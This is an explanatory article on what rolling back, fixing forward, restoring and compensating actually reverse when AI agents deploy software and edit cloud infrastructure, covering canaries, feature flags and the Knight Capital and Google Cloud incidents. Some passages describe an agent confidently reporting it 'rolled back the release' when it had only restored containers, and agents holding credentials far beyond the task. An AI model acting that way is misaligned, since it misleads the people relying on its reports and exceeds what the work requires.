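# Deployment rollback and infrastructure-as-code state when AI agents change production systems

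## What it means to reverse a change to a running system

Deployment rollback means returning software in live use to an earlier version, usually because a newer one has gone wrong. Infrastructure as code means describing servers, networks and databases in text files, which a tool then turns into cloud resources. To reverse a change, engineers go back to the stored software versions and the old files. Both practices are older than AI agents, which are AI models that carry out tasks by issuing commands or calling tools. Agents now also deploy software and edit infrastructure, often faster than anyone can follow, so the people responsible need to know exactly what an undo restores.

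Reversing a change to a running system restores less than the word "reversing" suggests. *On system rollback and totalised fields* (Burgess and Couch, 2021) calls the belief in a generic undo button for arbitrary software "a persistent myth".

### Production systems and the commands that change them

Production means the running systems and data that real users depend on, as opposed to the copies that engineers keep for testing. A deployment moves production software from one version to another. That move can fail in either direction even when both versions work on their own. *Ensuring rollback safety during deployments*, an article from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, describes servers that signal each other every five seconds to show that they are running. A new version changes only that interval, to ten seconds. During the deployment, the old servers receive no signal from the new ones for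 more than five seconds, treat them as dead and close the connections.

Many applications run in containers, which bundle a program with the files it needs and share the machine's operating system. Engineers start a container from an image, a package that never changes after it is built, so the previous version stays available exactly as it last ran. Kubernetes, an open-source system that Google released in 2014, starts containers, replaces the ones that fail and spreads traffic among them. Its *Overview* says container rollbacks are quick because images don't change.

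The containers depend on cloud resources: the virtual machines, disks, networks, databases and encryption keys that a company rents from a provider. AWS's *Control planes and data planes* distinguishes the work a resource does, such as reading and writing to a disk, from the administrative interface used to create, read, update, delete and list resources. Programs use that interface by sending requests known as API calls. A single call to launch a virtual machine makes the provider find a host with spare capacity, attach a network interface, prepare a disk and issue credentials. Requesting a deletion is just as easy. Weber, Wada and colleagues (2012) warned in *Automatic Undo for Cloud Management via AI Planning* that an administrator could delete a production disk "with a few wrong API calls".

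An agent uses the same interface. *Tracking State Footprints* (Mraz, Şerban and colleagues, 2027) describes the usual arrangement, in which the model only produces text and a surrounding program called the harness extracts the tool calls, checks permissions, runs the calls and returns the results to the model. If the harness runs in a terminal where an engineer has logged in to the cloud provider, its calls carry the engineer's credentials. The provider checks whether those credentials permit the call, regardless of whether a person or a model composed it.

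### An online shop and four changes

Imagine an online shop that takes 200 requests a second, or 12,000 a minute. One request in a hundred places an order, which makes two orders a second. The shop's application runs in containers on Kubernetes. Terraform, an infrastructure-as-code tool from the company HashiCorp, created its network and its PostgreSQL database. A cloud key encrypts its stored files, such as invoices. The team asks an agent to improve the checkout, and the agent does four things:

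1. It ships version 2 of the application in place of version 1.
2. It renames the column `address` in the `orders` table to `shipping_address`, to match the new code.
3. It raises the number of connections the database will accept from 100 to 300.
4. It rotates the encryption key, meaning that a new key takes over from the old one.

Version 2 has a fault that charges one customer in ten twice for delivery. By the time someone notices, five minutes later, it has handled 60,000 requests and 600 orders, and overcharged 60 customers. An engineer says "undo it".

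### Rollback, fix forward, restore, compensate

The engineer may mean rollback, which is returning a named part of the system to an earlier version or setting. Here that would mean starting version 1's containers again. Microsoft's guidance on failed deployments defines the target of a rollback as the last-known-good state, which is not necessarily the prior version of the application. Version 1 was healthy when the table had a column called `address`, but the table now has only `shipping_address`. If the team restores version 1 and nothing else, the shop will be running a combination of code and table it has never run before, and every query that names `address` will fail. The checkout had been overcharging a tenth of customers, and now it would stop working for all of them.

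The rename is easy to reverse on its own. PostgreSQL's *ALTER TABLE* command can rename a column or restore its old name in one line, and renaming has no effect on the stored data, according to the manual (quoted by Klaver, 2018, on the PostgreSQL mailing list). Each of the two changes has an exact inverse, but the shop still breaks if the team reverses only one. Data that the new version has written can cause the same problem. AWS describes a release that starts compressing what it saves to disk. Once it has saved anything, returning to the old version is unsafe because the old code cannot decompress the data.

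Fixing forward means repairing a bad change with another change. The team leaves version 2's column and settings alone and ships version 3, which charges for delivery once. Engineers disagree about how much checking such a fix should get. Sousa and Correia (2026), in *Patterns for Designing CI/CD Workflows*, describe a fast lane for urgent fixes as the alternative to rollback, and accept that these fixes don't go through the full set of automated checks. Microsoft wants urgent fixes to pass every quality gate, with shorter observation periods. Microsoft's rule looks better for fixes written by an agent, because the agent can produce version 3 in a minute but may be working from the same misunderstanding that produced version 2.

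Restoring is rebuilding lost data from a copy. If the agent had deleted the `orders` table, no earlier version of the application would help, and the team would have to load a backup. A backup holds only the data that existed when it was made, so if it is six hours old, the shop is missing 43,200 orders. Some database services keep enough of a record to rebuild the data as of a chosen moment, which reduces the loss, but only if that record existed before the deletion. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) requires any tool it gives to agents that drops a database to save the database's structure and rows first, because nothing can reconstruct them afterwards.

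Rolling back the application stops further overcharging but doesn't return the money already taken from the 60 customers. For that, the shop needs a compensating action, which is a new action that offsets an effect nobody can undo. Here it is a refund. In the travel website example in Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction pattern*, a customer cancels an itinerary and the system cancels each flight in it, but the airline's rules may allow only a partial refund. Compensation doesn't have to return the data to its original state. It can also fail halfway, so Microsoft advises recording its progress and making each step safe to repeat, so that a retry doesn't refund a customer twice. *NaSh* (2025), a design for a command line driven by a language model, notes a similar limit with some cloud calls, where a user can undo the action but not the payment.

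Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, sort agents' actions along similar lines. Some actions only read, and leave nothing to undo. An action *a* is reversible if there is a second action *a*⁻¹ such that doing *a* and then *a*⁻¹ leaves the world as it was. It is compensable if no exact inverse exists but some later action gives an acceptable result, and irreversible if nothing does or the cost is prohibitive. Assigning tools to these categories in advance is harder than it looks. The paper gives creating and deleting a file as a reversible pair. Deleting a file the agent has just created does restore the earlier state, but recreating a deleted file brings it back empty. Deleting the shop's `orders` table is likewise irreversible unless the backup worked.

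### Desired state and actual state

Kubernetes and Terraform both start from a description of what should exist, called the desired state. The actual state is what currently exists in the cloud or the cluster. Kubernetes' *Controllers* compares the arrangement to a thermostat, which turns the heating on or off to bring a room close to the temperature a person has set. In a cluster, control programs continuously bring the actual state closer to the desired state, a process called reconciliation. Terraform does this when someone runs it, and keeps a state file that maps entries in the code to real resources, as HashiCorp's *Purpose of Terraform State* explains.

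When engineers roll back a change, they often restore the old description of the desired state and let the tool move the actual state towards it. This reverses changes to whatever the description covers, but not the other effects the change had while it was live.

The shop's Terraform files describe the database's size and settings but contain none of its rows. If the agent had deleted the database, applying last week's files would create a new one with the right name and size but no orders in it, and Terraform's comparison would show no differences. If the agent raised the connection limit by editing the Terraform files, restoring the old files and applying them should bring it back to 100. If it raised the limit with a direct call to the cloud provider, the limit in the files was 100 all along, so there is no edit to revert.

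A restored resource may differ from the original. Weber, Wada and colleagues (2013) studied this problem on Amazon's cloud in *Supporting Undoability in Systems Operations*. An administrator cannot copy an old snapshot over the current system, because the provider accepts only a fixed set of calls, some of which cannot be reversed. For example, starting a stopped virtual machine does not fully undo the stop, since the machine may return with a different network address. The researchers' solution was to have the administrator list the properties that must be restored and then check whether the planned operations can restore them. The list can usually omit creation times, but it must include a network address that a payment company has on its list of approved callers.

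Weber and colleagues also built an undo system on this basis. It recorded a checkpoint, searched for a sequence of calls leading back to it, and replaced each deletion with a stand-in until the administrator confirmed it. They reported that a ten-step undo took about 145 seconds. In that time, the shop would receive another 29,000 requests. The system covered the resources and the connections between them, but they left the resources' contents, such as a running machine's memory, to future work.

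Burgess and Couch give a general explanation of why restoring the earlier description is not enough. They distinguish two ways of changing a setting *X*. A relative change adds an amount *d*, and subtracting *d* reverses it. An absolute change sets *X* to a value *q*, whatever it was before. It has no inverse because every starting value leads to the same result, which is also why nobody can divide by zero. The old value can be restored only if it was recorded before the change.

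Suppose the agent raised the limit from 100 to 300, and a colleague then added 50 for a new reporting tool, bringing it to 350. Subtracting the agent's 200 gives 150 and keeps the colleague's change. Setting the limit back to 100 removes that change, and the reporting tool may start to fail without anyone connecting the failure to the checkout. Burgess and Couch still favour absolute changes, because their result is predictable no matter what happened in between. Terraform and Kubernetes mostly work that way too, so using them to restore an earlier setting can overwrite other people's work.

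They also distinguish a journal, the list of intended changes, from a history, the sequence of states the system actually passed through. Running the journal backwards recovers the starting point only if every step has an inverse and nothing outside the journal has affected the system. In one of their examples, an administrator removes a firewall and later puts it back. If a virus got in meanwhile, the machine is still infected. At 200 requests a second, the shop receives input from outside the journal every five milliseconds. They conclude that rollback is not well defined without control of the entire system, and that reapplying an old configuration is a decision about how to go forward.

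This claim seems right for whole systems, but it is too strict for parts that hold no data of their own. Version 1's containers start from an unchanging image and keep nothing between requests, so bringing them back is about as close to a true return as is possible in operations work. Any claim that a change was reversed should therefore name the part of the system it covers.

### What an agent changes

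All of this applies whether a person, a script or an agent gives the command. Administrators deleted the wrong disk, and scripts sent hundreds of calls in a few seconds, decades before agents existed. But an engineer normally writes a script in advance, a colleague can read it, and it does the same thing each time. An agent composes its commands as it works. Mraz and colleagues point out that a second run of the same task may produce different actions, so a team cannot count on replaying the run to find out what happened.

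An agent's speed also makes the cause of a problem harder to find. An engineer making the shop's four changes by hand might take an afternoon and check the error rate after each one. An agent can make all four in under a minute. The monitoring then shows one jump in complaints with four possible causes, and reversing the wrong change adds a fifth. Mraz and colleagues write that most external systems are designed for "human-paced clients" whose requests are infrequent, deliberate and mostly correct.

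Several agents working at once can also act on outdated information. In one of Mraz and colleagues' experiments, agents had to remove an obsolete argument from Django, a framework for building websites. They succeeded when they worked one after another. When the planner let them work in parallel and controlled only the order of the tasks, they finished about 40 percent sooner but broke code that depended on other agents' edits. A corrected plan that also tracked what each agent read and wrote succeeded, and it still ran 1.23 times as fast as the one-at-a-time version. These averages come from five runs, and the task ended with a test suite to catch the damage, which a production database may not have.

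Permissions matter because people tend to give an agent their own. The engineer who asked for a better checkout may hold credentials that can also delete the database, since a person occasionally needs that power and rarely uses it by accident. The agent gets all of that access, even though improving the checkout requires very little of it.

An agent can also be wrong about what a command covers. It might report that it has "rolled back the release" when it has restored the containers but left the column renamed, or assume that rotating a key also re-encrypts the old invoices. People make these mistakes too, but an agent can act on one immediately and describe the result as confidently as if the assumption were true. A more capable model should make fewer such errors and might take a backup first, but it still cannot recall a settled payment. Zhai and colleagues therefore attribute the limit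 to the actions available to the agent rather than the quality of its planning.

*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agent memory, found that researchers use "rollback" for correcting an agent's stored information as well as for undoing its effects on the outside world. The first is easy, since software can always cut an agent's working context back to an earlier point. If the shop's engineer rewinds the agent's conversation to before the rename, the column is still called `shipping_address`, but the agent has no record of renaming it. Unless it checks the database again, its next query will use the old name, `address`.

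## Blue-green and canary deployments and the traffic already served

Restarting version 1's containers does not help the shop's customers until the load balancer sends their requests there. The load balancer receives every request and passes it to one of the servers. Blue-green and canary deployments both change how it divides requests between an old version and a new one. They differ in how much traffic the new version gets before anyone knows whether it works.

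### Switching all the traffic at once

In a blue-green deployment, the old version (blue) and the new version (green) run side by side, and all customer traffic moves from blue to green in a single step. *Amazon ECS blue/green service deployments workflow* describes the procedure for ECS, AWS's container service. On Kubernetes, which the shop uses, add-on tools such as Argo Rollouts handle blue-green deployments.

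1. ECS starts green next to blue. Green gets no customer traffic yet.
2. The load balancer runs health checks on green, and the deployment stops here if green fails them.
3. Engineers can send test requests to green while customers stay on blue.
4. The load balancer moves 100 percent of customer traffic to green.
5. Both versions keep running for a set period, the bake time, while ECS monitors alarms.
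6. ECS shuts blue down, unless the team has chosen to keep it.

During step 5, the team can go back by pointing the load balancer at blue again. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of its handbook on running reliable services, calls this "a trivial reversal of the router change". This requires a second full set of servers, so if the shop normally runs 20 containers, it pays for 40 until the bake time ends. Once ECS has shut blue down, going back requires a new deployment of version 1, with containers to start and check. Shortening the bake time saves money but leaves less time in which the team can go back quickly.

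### Sending a small share first

A canary deployment sends a small share of customer traffic to the new version and waits before sending the rest. AWS's *Amazon ECS canary deployments* recommends starting with 5 to 10 percent and watching for 10 to 30 minutes. If an alarm is triggered, ECS returns the canary's share to the old version, which has been serving nearly all the traffic. Otherwise, ECS moves the remaining traffic all at once, and from then on the release works like a blue-green deployment, including the bake time. AWS's *Amazon ECS now supports built-in Linear and Canary deployments* (2025) also introduced a more gradual option, which raises the share in equal steps, for example 10 percent at a time, with a wait after each.

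If a stage of an ECS deployment is still unfinished after 24 hours, ECS treats the deployment as failed and starts a rollback to the old version. This is a sensible default for releases that an agent starts and then abandons.

### Requests in progress, sessions and caches

Switching back affects only new requests. If a customer's payment is halfway through version 2 at the time, version 2 normally finishes it. Before removing a server, the load balancer stops sending it new requests and gives it time to finish the ones it has, which engineers call connection draining. The default wait is 300 seconds, according to AWS's *Edit target group attributes for your Application Load Balancer*. A checkout request takes a few seconds at most, so few customers will have a payment in progress during the switch, but version 2 can still overcharge one of them after it. Cutting the connections immediately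 would be worse, because the shop might not know whether an interrupted payment had gone through.

A "5 percent canary" usually receives 5 percent of requests, which can come from far more than 5 percent of customers. If the load balancer chooses a version separately for each request, a customer who makes 20 requests has a 64 percent chance of reaching the new version at least once (1 − 0.95²⁰). The same customer may also switch versions between clicks. Sticky sessions prevent most of this by using a cookie to keep a customer on the same server, for up to seven days on AWS. But a rollback removes that server, along with anything stored only in its memory, such as a half-filled basket.

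Caches, which store earlier results so that servers don't have to recompute them, can carry a fault across a rollback. If both versions share a cache, version 2 may store a wrong delivery price there, and version 1 will show it to customers until the entry expires or someone clears it. In *The Rollback Is the Product*, the software blogger paddo (2026) gives the same warning about content that has already spread to caches outside the company's own servers.

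Newly started servers are often slow until their caches fill. AWS's load balancer has a "slow start" setting that gradually raises a new server's share of traffic, but it doesn't apply to servers that join an empty group together. After a late rollback, freshly started version 1 containers may therefore respond slowly for the first few minutes.

### What the old version must be able to read

A clean rollback requires that the old version still exists and can read everything the new version wrote. The new version can break the second condition within seconds of release, as soon as it saves its first order.

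AWS deals with this by splitting a change of data format into two releases. Suppose the shop wants to save baskets as JSON instead of XML, both common text formats. The first release can read both formats but still writes XML. The second starts writing JSON. If the second goes wrong, the team can return to the first, which can still read every basket. The team cannot go back any further, because the original version can't read JSON. AWS therefore usually waits a few days between the two releases and checks that every server is running the first before starting the second.

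A rollback can lose data without producing an error. Suppose version 2 adds a field for delivery instructions to each saved order. After a rollback, version 1 opens an order to mark it as shipped, ignores the field it doesn't recognise, and saves the order without the instructions. AWS avoids this, where it can, by writing software that keeps unknown fields when it saves a record.

AWS also tests rollbacks in advance. Engineers deploy the new version to half of a test fleet, then to all of it, and then roll it back in the same stages, with realistic traffic running throughout. They had once missed a fault because each service in the test environment had only one server, so the two versions never ran together.

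In a canary deployment, the two versions share data from the first request, so an incompatible change does damage before anyone tries to roll back. With a 5 percent canary running, the agent's column rename would break version 1's checkout while version 1 still had 95 percent of the traffic. Dauginis and Chen, in *Deployment Confidence in Era of AI Coding*, report outages of this kind at CloudKitchens, a company that processes restaurant orders. Version 2 would look much healthier than version 1, so an automatic check that only compares the two would promote version 2. Google advises also measuring each version against a fixed standard, which would at least show that the shop as a whole was failing.

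### How many customers a bad release reaches

Suppose the column is fine but version 2 has a fault that raises the share of failed requests from 0.5 percent to 2 percent. The shop takes 120,000 requests in ten minutes. A 5 percent canary handles 6,000 of them, which results in 90 extra failures. A full switch sends all 120,000 to version 2 and results in 1,800 extra failures. The number of double delivery charges, which affect one order in ten, also rises in proportion to the traffic version 2 receives.

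| In ten minutes | 5% canary | Full switch |
|---|---|---|
| Requests to version 2 | 6,000 | 120,000 |
| Extra failed requests | 90 | 1,800 |
| Orders through version 2 | 60 | 1,200 |
| Customers overcharged | 6 | 120 |

The canary's small size also makes the fault harder to see. During the canary, the error rate for the whole shop rises only from 0.5 to 0.575 percent, which looks like ordinary variation, so engineers have to measure each version separately.

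Canary deployments also need fine control over the share of traffic that goes to the new version. CloudKitchens at first set this share by the number of servers. When a service had only two, adding one server with the new code and one with the old code for comparison meant that a quarter of customers got the new version. Dauginis and Chen's team later had the load balancer set the percentages directly.

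### How long detection takes

A team can estimate how many requests it needs before a difference in error rates is unlikely to be chance. Let *p*₁ be the old error rate and *p*₂ the new one. For a test with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm (5 percent significance) and an 80 percent chance of catching a real rise of this size (80 percent power), the usual approximation for the requests needed from each version is:

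*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

With *p*₁ = 0.005 and *p*₂ = 0.02, *n* is roughly 860 requests. The canary receives ten requests a second, so it takes about 86 seconds to reach that number and causes about 13 extra failures in that time.

A full switch would collect 860 requests in just over four seconds, with the same 13 extra failures. The canary needs as many requests to find the fault, but it limits the failures that follow while the metrics are gathered, the alarm is raised, and the team decides and switches back. Those steps take time however much traffic is flowing. If they take three minutes, the full switch causes another 540 extra failures, and the canary causes 27. The full switch also leaves no version 1 traffic to compare with, so the team has to compare before with after, and customers may be behaving differently by then.

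The estimate assumes one metric and one test at the end. Checking every few seconds and stopping at the first bad result produces more false alarms, and so does adding metrics. Google suggests using no more than about a dozen metrics. If twelve independent metrics each had a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, together they would flag 46 percent of good releases. CloudKitchens started by rolling back whenever any check failed, and the unnecessary rollbacks frustrated its engineers. It now lets only proven checks trigger a rollback, while newer ones page an engineer or record the result.

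Companies have automated this comparison for years. *Canary Analysis Service* (Davidovič and Beyer, 2018) describes a shared system at Google that analyses key metrics during a change, often without manual configuration. Results elsewhere look useful, though they come from the companies themselves. Dauginis and Chen report that canaries blocked more than 1,100 bad releases at CloudKitchens in the third quarter of 2025. That was 82 percent more than in the previous quarter, while the number of canary releases rose by 28 percent. Dauginis and Chen don't give a false-alarm rate, and a language model did most of the labelling they use to track it. The payment company Stripe automatically rolled back 1,100 of 5,978 releases in a year, according to paddo, but never disclosed how many were false alarms.

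### Faults that the test misses

The test above would miss the double delivery charge, because version 2 takes the money, saves the order and returns a success code, so the error rate doesn't change. To catch the fault, the team has to think in advance of a check on the content of each order, such as a rule that every order has exactly one delivery charge. With that rule in place, the canary's 60 orders would almost certainly expose the fault (the chance that none of them is overcharged is about 0.2 percent).

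A canary can also miss failures that affect few customers. If one request in 10,000 comes from a customer with an unusual tax status, and version 2 fails on every such request, there is a 55 percent chance that the canary's 6,000 requests include none of them. Some performance faults appear only at peak load, so a canary at three in the morning won't find them. If version 2 corrupts data slowly, for example by rounding stored prices slightly wrong, the first sign may be a mismatch in the accounts at the end of the month, long after ECS has removed version 1.

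A missing feature can also go unnoticed. Dauginis and Chen give the example of a release that accidentally deletes an endpoint, an address that other programs call. The new version then has no error rate for that endpoint to compare with the old version's. CloudKitchens now also tracks important operations from start to finish across all its services, so a drop in completed orders can stop a release even when every service looks healthy.

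Google Cloud's *Canary analysis* reports an estimate by Waze, Google's navigation app, that canaries could prevent a quarter of its incidents, including most of those that users would notice. This is a large benefit for a ten-minute wait, but most incidents would still happen.

### The traffic already served

Switching traffic back has no effect on requests that version 2 has already answered. In the ten-minute canary, version 2 took 60 orders, charged 60 cards, six of them too much, and sent 60 confirmation emails. It also saved the orders, which version 1 now has to handle, and passed them to the warehouse. The warehouse system receives no notice of the rollback, and someone may already be packing the orders.

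Correcting this takes a compensating action for each effect: a refund, a second email, a message to the warehouse. paddo points out that a team has to write the code for these actions before needing it. The team also has to know which orders to correct. If the shop saves the version number with each order, the team can find the 60 orders with a simple database query. Otherwise, someone has to reconstruct the list from logs.

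A team can try to avoid serving customers from version 2 by copying live requests to it and discarding its responses, a method called traffic teeing or shadowing. This works well for pages that only display something. A copied checkout request could charge the card a second time unless the team replaces the payment provider with a stand-in, in which case the test doesn't cover the real payment. Google similarly warns that artificial test traffic on billing systems can charge actual customers.

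### When the record and the running version disagree

Before correcting anything, an engineer or agent needs to know which version is live, and the deployment record can be wrong about that. *Audit-First Rollback Semantics for Safety-Critical Deployment Pipelines* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways this can happen in a system that updates a robot arm's software. In the first, the program that checks the canary's metrics crashes because another module has started writing times without a time zone. The system records the deployment as failed, but the new version is still live. In the second, the rollback function fails, for example because another upgrade has meanwhile changed the list of active versions, but the system records the rollback as successful.

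Either mistake could mislead the shop's agent. It reads that version 2 failed, reasonably assumes version 1 is back, and renames the column to `address` to suit version 1. But version 2 is still serving customers, and the rename breaks its checkout.

The proposed audit-first method treats the canary phase as provisional. Before the new version goes live, the system prepares a rollback function that can restore the old version, and sets a deadline for ending the phase. If anything fails before the phase ends, the system runs the rollback function and then writes the final record. It writes "rolled back" if the function succeeded and "failed" if it did not, in which case a person must check what is running. The method is called audit-first, even though the record is written last, because the system forces the live version to match the record and not the other way round.

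Qin and colleagues tested the audit-first rule by injecting failures at twelve points across the metrics check, the rollback function and the writing of the record. Half of the 1,200 trials used the rule, and the other half used the same system with the rollback call removed. The record matched the live version in all 600 audit-first trials and in 200 of the others. They acknowledge that much of that gap was inevitable, since a system that never calls the rollback function will leave the new version live. The more useful finding is that the method behaved as designed in every trial and finished within 335 milliseconds in 95 percent of them.

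A matching record doesn't mean the rollback succeeded, however. In 200 of the 600 audit-first trials, the rollback function failed, the new version stayed live, and the record correctly showed a failure. In another 50, the system withdrew a version that had passed its canary, because it couldn't save the record of the promotion. The trials ran in a single process with a 0.3-second canary and covered only errors the program can catch. If the operating system kills the process between the rollback and the record, someone has to resolve the case by hand.

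Qin and colleagues accept that an ordinary web service may prefer to leave a half-finished release running, since downtime usually costs more. For a shop whose agent acts on the record, the audit-first rule still seems worth the roughly 30 lines of code it needs at each provisional stage. But they overstate the effect of a recorded rollback when they write that afterward "the system behaves as if the deploy never happened". This is true of the running version, but the six overcharged customers still need refunds.

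### Agents that release and judge canaries

paddo reports that Guillermo Rauch, head of the hosting company Vercel, put the share of its deployments started by agents at more than half in June 2026, up from under 3 percent six months earlier. The figure includes previews that ordinary users never see.

A canary takes ten minutes no matter how fast the agent wrote the code. Google strongly advises running only one at a time, because overlapping canaries distort each other's measurements, so the team can test at most six releases an hour. An agent that produces a change every minute will add ten more to the queue during each canary. The team can let them wait, or combine them into one release and lose track of which change caused a fault. Teams often save time by cancelling the current run when a newer change arrives, but Sousa and Correia exclude jobs with irreversible side effects from this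 practice.

Agents can also decide whether a canary passes. *AI-Augmented CI/CD Pipelines* (Baqar, Naqvi and Khanda, 2025) describes a design in which an agent reads the metrics and logs, proposes an action and gives a confidence score. A separate program with fixed rules lets the agent roll back a canary without approval if the score is above 0.8. Agents gain powers in stages, and they can automatically roll back canaries with up to 20 percent of traffic before they can promote a release. This order makes sense because a mistaken rollback usually only delays a release, while a mistaken promotion exposes all users to a faulty one. The evidence that the design works is weak. The results are partly simulated, and recovery time falls from 72 to 41 minutes in the paper's text but from 65 to 48 in its table. The confidence score also comes from the agent itself, so an agent that is confident but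 wrong can still pass the threshold.

In other work, AI recommends what to do with a release but does not make the decision. Torun et al. (2025), in *Past, Present, and Future of Bug Tracking in the Generative AI Era*, would let language models recommend pausing or reversing a release, but argue that people must remain accountable for it. In *Canary Decision Room*, a demonstration by Oh, four agents investigate a release and submit a recommendation to a separate gate.

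A statistical test is cheaper than a language model for comparing two error rates, and it gives the same answer each time. An agent might be more useful for reading the canary's orders, where it could notice two delivery charges on one receipt. This should be a different agent from the one that wrote version 2.

The agent that wrote version 2 should also not change it while the canary is running. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) sets this rule for agents that modify themselves, and treats any version that changes during a canary as a new candidate. If the shop's agent patches version 2 after four minutes, the ten minutes of data come from two different programs. The paper also requires a stop condition and someone with explicit authority to stop the canary. For agents that can change records or trigger outside workflows, it suggests shadowing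 or human approval may be more appropriate than live traffic.

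## Feature flags, kill switches and versioned configuration

A feature flag is a setting, read while the program runs, that turns a behaviour on or off without a new deployment. It works inside a single version of the program, whereas a canary deployment routes customers' requests between versions. If the shop's agent had put its new checkout behind a flag named `new_checkout`, version 2 would contain both the old and the new way of charging for delivery, and would check the flag on each request to choose between them. A kill switch is a flag meant for turning a feature off quickly.

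### How a program reads a flag

Cloudflare's *Introducing Flagship* (2026) describes the flag service of Cloudflare, a company whose network sits between many websites and their visitors. A change to a flag takes effect in four steps:

1. An engineer changes the flag, and the service saves the new rules in a central store, along with a record of the change.
2. Within seconds, the service copies the rules to Cloudflare's data centres around the world.
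3. When a request arrives, the program asks for the flag by name and passes on facts about the customer, such as an ID and a country.
4. The service checks the flag's rules in order of priority, and the first rule that matches determines the answer.

A rule can apply to a percentage of customers. The service converts each customer's ID into a fixed number and uses it to decide who is included. A customer therefore sees the same checkout on every click, and raising the share from 5 to 10 percent keeps the original 5 percent included.

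Other services keep the rules on the customer's own servers. *Key Concepts*, from the feature-flag vendor LaunchDarkly, explains that a server downloads all the rules when it starts, holds them in memory and listens for updates. The server can then check a flag without making a network request.

### When the flag service is unreachable

A program needs a value for each flag even if the flag service is down. OpenFeature, an open standard for flag libraries, requires programmers to supply a default value every time they check a flag. Under its *Flag Evaluation API*, the library must return that default whenever a check fails, so that the failure doesn't crash the program. The standard also discourages libraries from logging each check, because a busy program would flood its logs. A team that adds no monitoring could therefore run on defaults for hours without noticing.

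LaunchDarkly says that during an outage, servers that were already connected keep using the last rules they received, while newly started ones use the default until they can connect. Suppose the shop has turned `new_checkout` off because of the double delivery charges, but the default in the code is "on". The flag service then goes down, and Kubernetes replaces five of the shop's 20 containers. The five replacements run the new checkout and overcharge about three customers a minute, although the flag is still off in the central store.

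A default of "off" would prevent this, unless the outage started before anyone turned the flag off. In that case, the running containers would keep the "on" they last received, and the team could restart them to restore the default.

Defaults also go out of date. LaunchDarkly's *Fallback Values* warns that an outdated default can cause incorrect behaviour in an outage. For example, if a new checkout has been live for a year, a default of "off" sends customers to the old checkout, whose code nobody has maintained in that time.

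### What turning a flag off reverses

The faulty checkout overcharges 12 customers a minute. If the old containers are gone and redeploying version 1 takes ten minutes, another 120 customers are overcharged. Turning off the feature flag reduces that to about two if the change reaches every server in ten seconds. A blue-green switch is just as fast while the old version is still running, but it withdraws the whole release rather than only the new checkout.

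This could also avoid the problem with the renamed column, because the old checkout in version 2 can use `shipping_address` if the agent updated it. If the agent updated only the new checkout, turning the flag off would stop every order.

Turning the flag off, like switching traffic, affects only new requests. It doesn't undo the double charges, the confirmation emails or the renamed column. If the flag changes during a purchase, a customer could also see the delivery price from one checkout and pay the price from the other. Saving the flag's value with the basket prevents this.

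Effects can also accumulate while a flag is set incorrectly. On 19 May 2025, a configuration change at Google Cloud mistakenly turned off a flag that controlled how virtual machines' states were passed to other parts of the system. Machines that Google was reclaiming got stuck while shutting down, and the backlog slowed the creation of new ones. Google Cloud's *Google Compute Engine (GCE) issue impacting multiple dependent GCP services across zones* (2025) reports that the rollback ended at 3:55 the next morning. Delays returned to normal at 5:15, presumably because the system still had to clear the backlog.

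### Knight Capital and the reused flag

In August 2012 Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of US stock trading, lost more than $460 million after reusing an old flag, according to *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) from the SEC, the US market regulator. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying the findings.

Knight's order router split each customer order into smaller ones and sent those to the market. A flag activated one of the router's functions, Power Peg, which Knight stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. In 2005 Knight moved the code that counted the shares already traded, which Power Peg needed in order to stop, and did not retest Power Peg. In 2012 Knight reused the flag in code for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange, intending to delete Power Peg at the same time.

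The rollout began on 27 July, a few servers at a time. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody noticed. The trading programme did not open until 1 August, so the staged rollout had probably not exercised the flag. That morning, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly, but the eighth ran Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it received no signal that the customer's order was complete. In 45 minutes, 212 customer orders produced four million trades.

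While looking for the cause, Knight uninstalled the new code from the seven healthy servers. Those servers still had Power Peg, and incoming orders still carried the flag, so the servers began to fail in the same way. The rollback restored the last version that had worked, but that version had worked only with the flag off. Removing the flag from incoming orders would probably have stopped Power Peg on all eight servers.

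Reusing the flag was safe only if every server had the new code, and Knight had no procedure for checking that. Its systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning "Power Peg disabled" before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. Stopping the router did not cancel the trades. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold another $3.15 billion short. It lost the $460 million on those positions. According to the SEC (2013), Knight later paid $12 million to settle the charges.

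### Google Cloud and the code that never ran

Google Cloud's worldwide outage of 12 June 2025 began in Service Control, a program that checks whether each API request is authorized and within its quota. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a status page from a Google customer, reprints Google's report.

On 29 May, Google added a quota check to Service Control and released it region by region. The rollout revealed no fault because the new code ran only when a certain kind of policy was present, and none was. On 12 June, a policy with blank fields entered the database, which copied it around the world within seconds. Service Control crashed on the blank fields in every region, restarted and crashed again.

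The new check had a "red button" for turning it off but no feature flag, so it was on everywhere until someone pressed the button. A flag would have kept the check off until engineers turned it on, a few projects at a time. *Quick takes on the GCP public incident write-up* (2025), from the reliability blog Surfing Complexity, finds it odd to have the button without a flag, since in the writer's experience such buttons are built on top of feature flags.

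The red button was also slow to deploy. Engineers knew the cause within ten minutes, but it took about 25 minutes to get the button ready and up to 40 to finish rolling it out. In some larger regions, so many copies of Service Control restarted together that they overloaded the database they read from, and full recovery took up to two hours and 40 minutes.

Google wrote that with a flag it would have caught the fault in staging, before customers were affected. That depends on whether its test data would have included a blank field. A gradual release that began on 29 May could have reached every region by 12 June without processing one, and the flag would then only have let Google turn the code off faster than the red button did. Google promised to put all changes to critical programs behind flags that are off by default, and to roll out this kind of data gradually. The gradual data rollout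 seems at least as important, because it would have limited the damage even if the flag had been on everywhere.

### Cloudflare and the kill switch that caused an outage

On 5 December 2025, Cloudflare caused an outage by using a kill switch. Cloudflare (2025) published its account the same day.

The company was gradually increasing how much of each request its firewall could inspect, to protect customers from a newly disclosed flaw in React, a tool for building websites. An internal testing tool couldn't handle the larger size. Engineers didn't need the tool at the time, and it had no effect on customer traffic, so they turned it off with the kill switch for firewall rules, which reaches every server within seconds.

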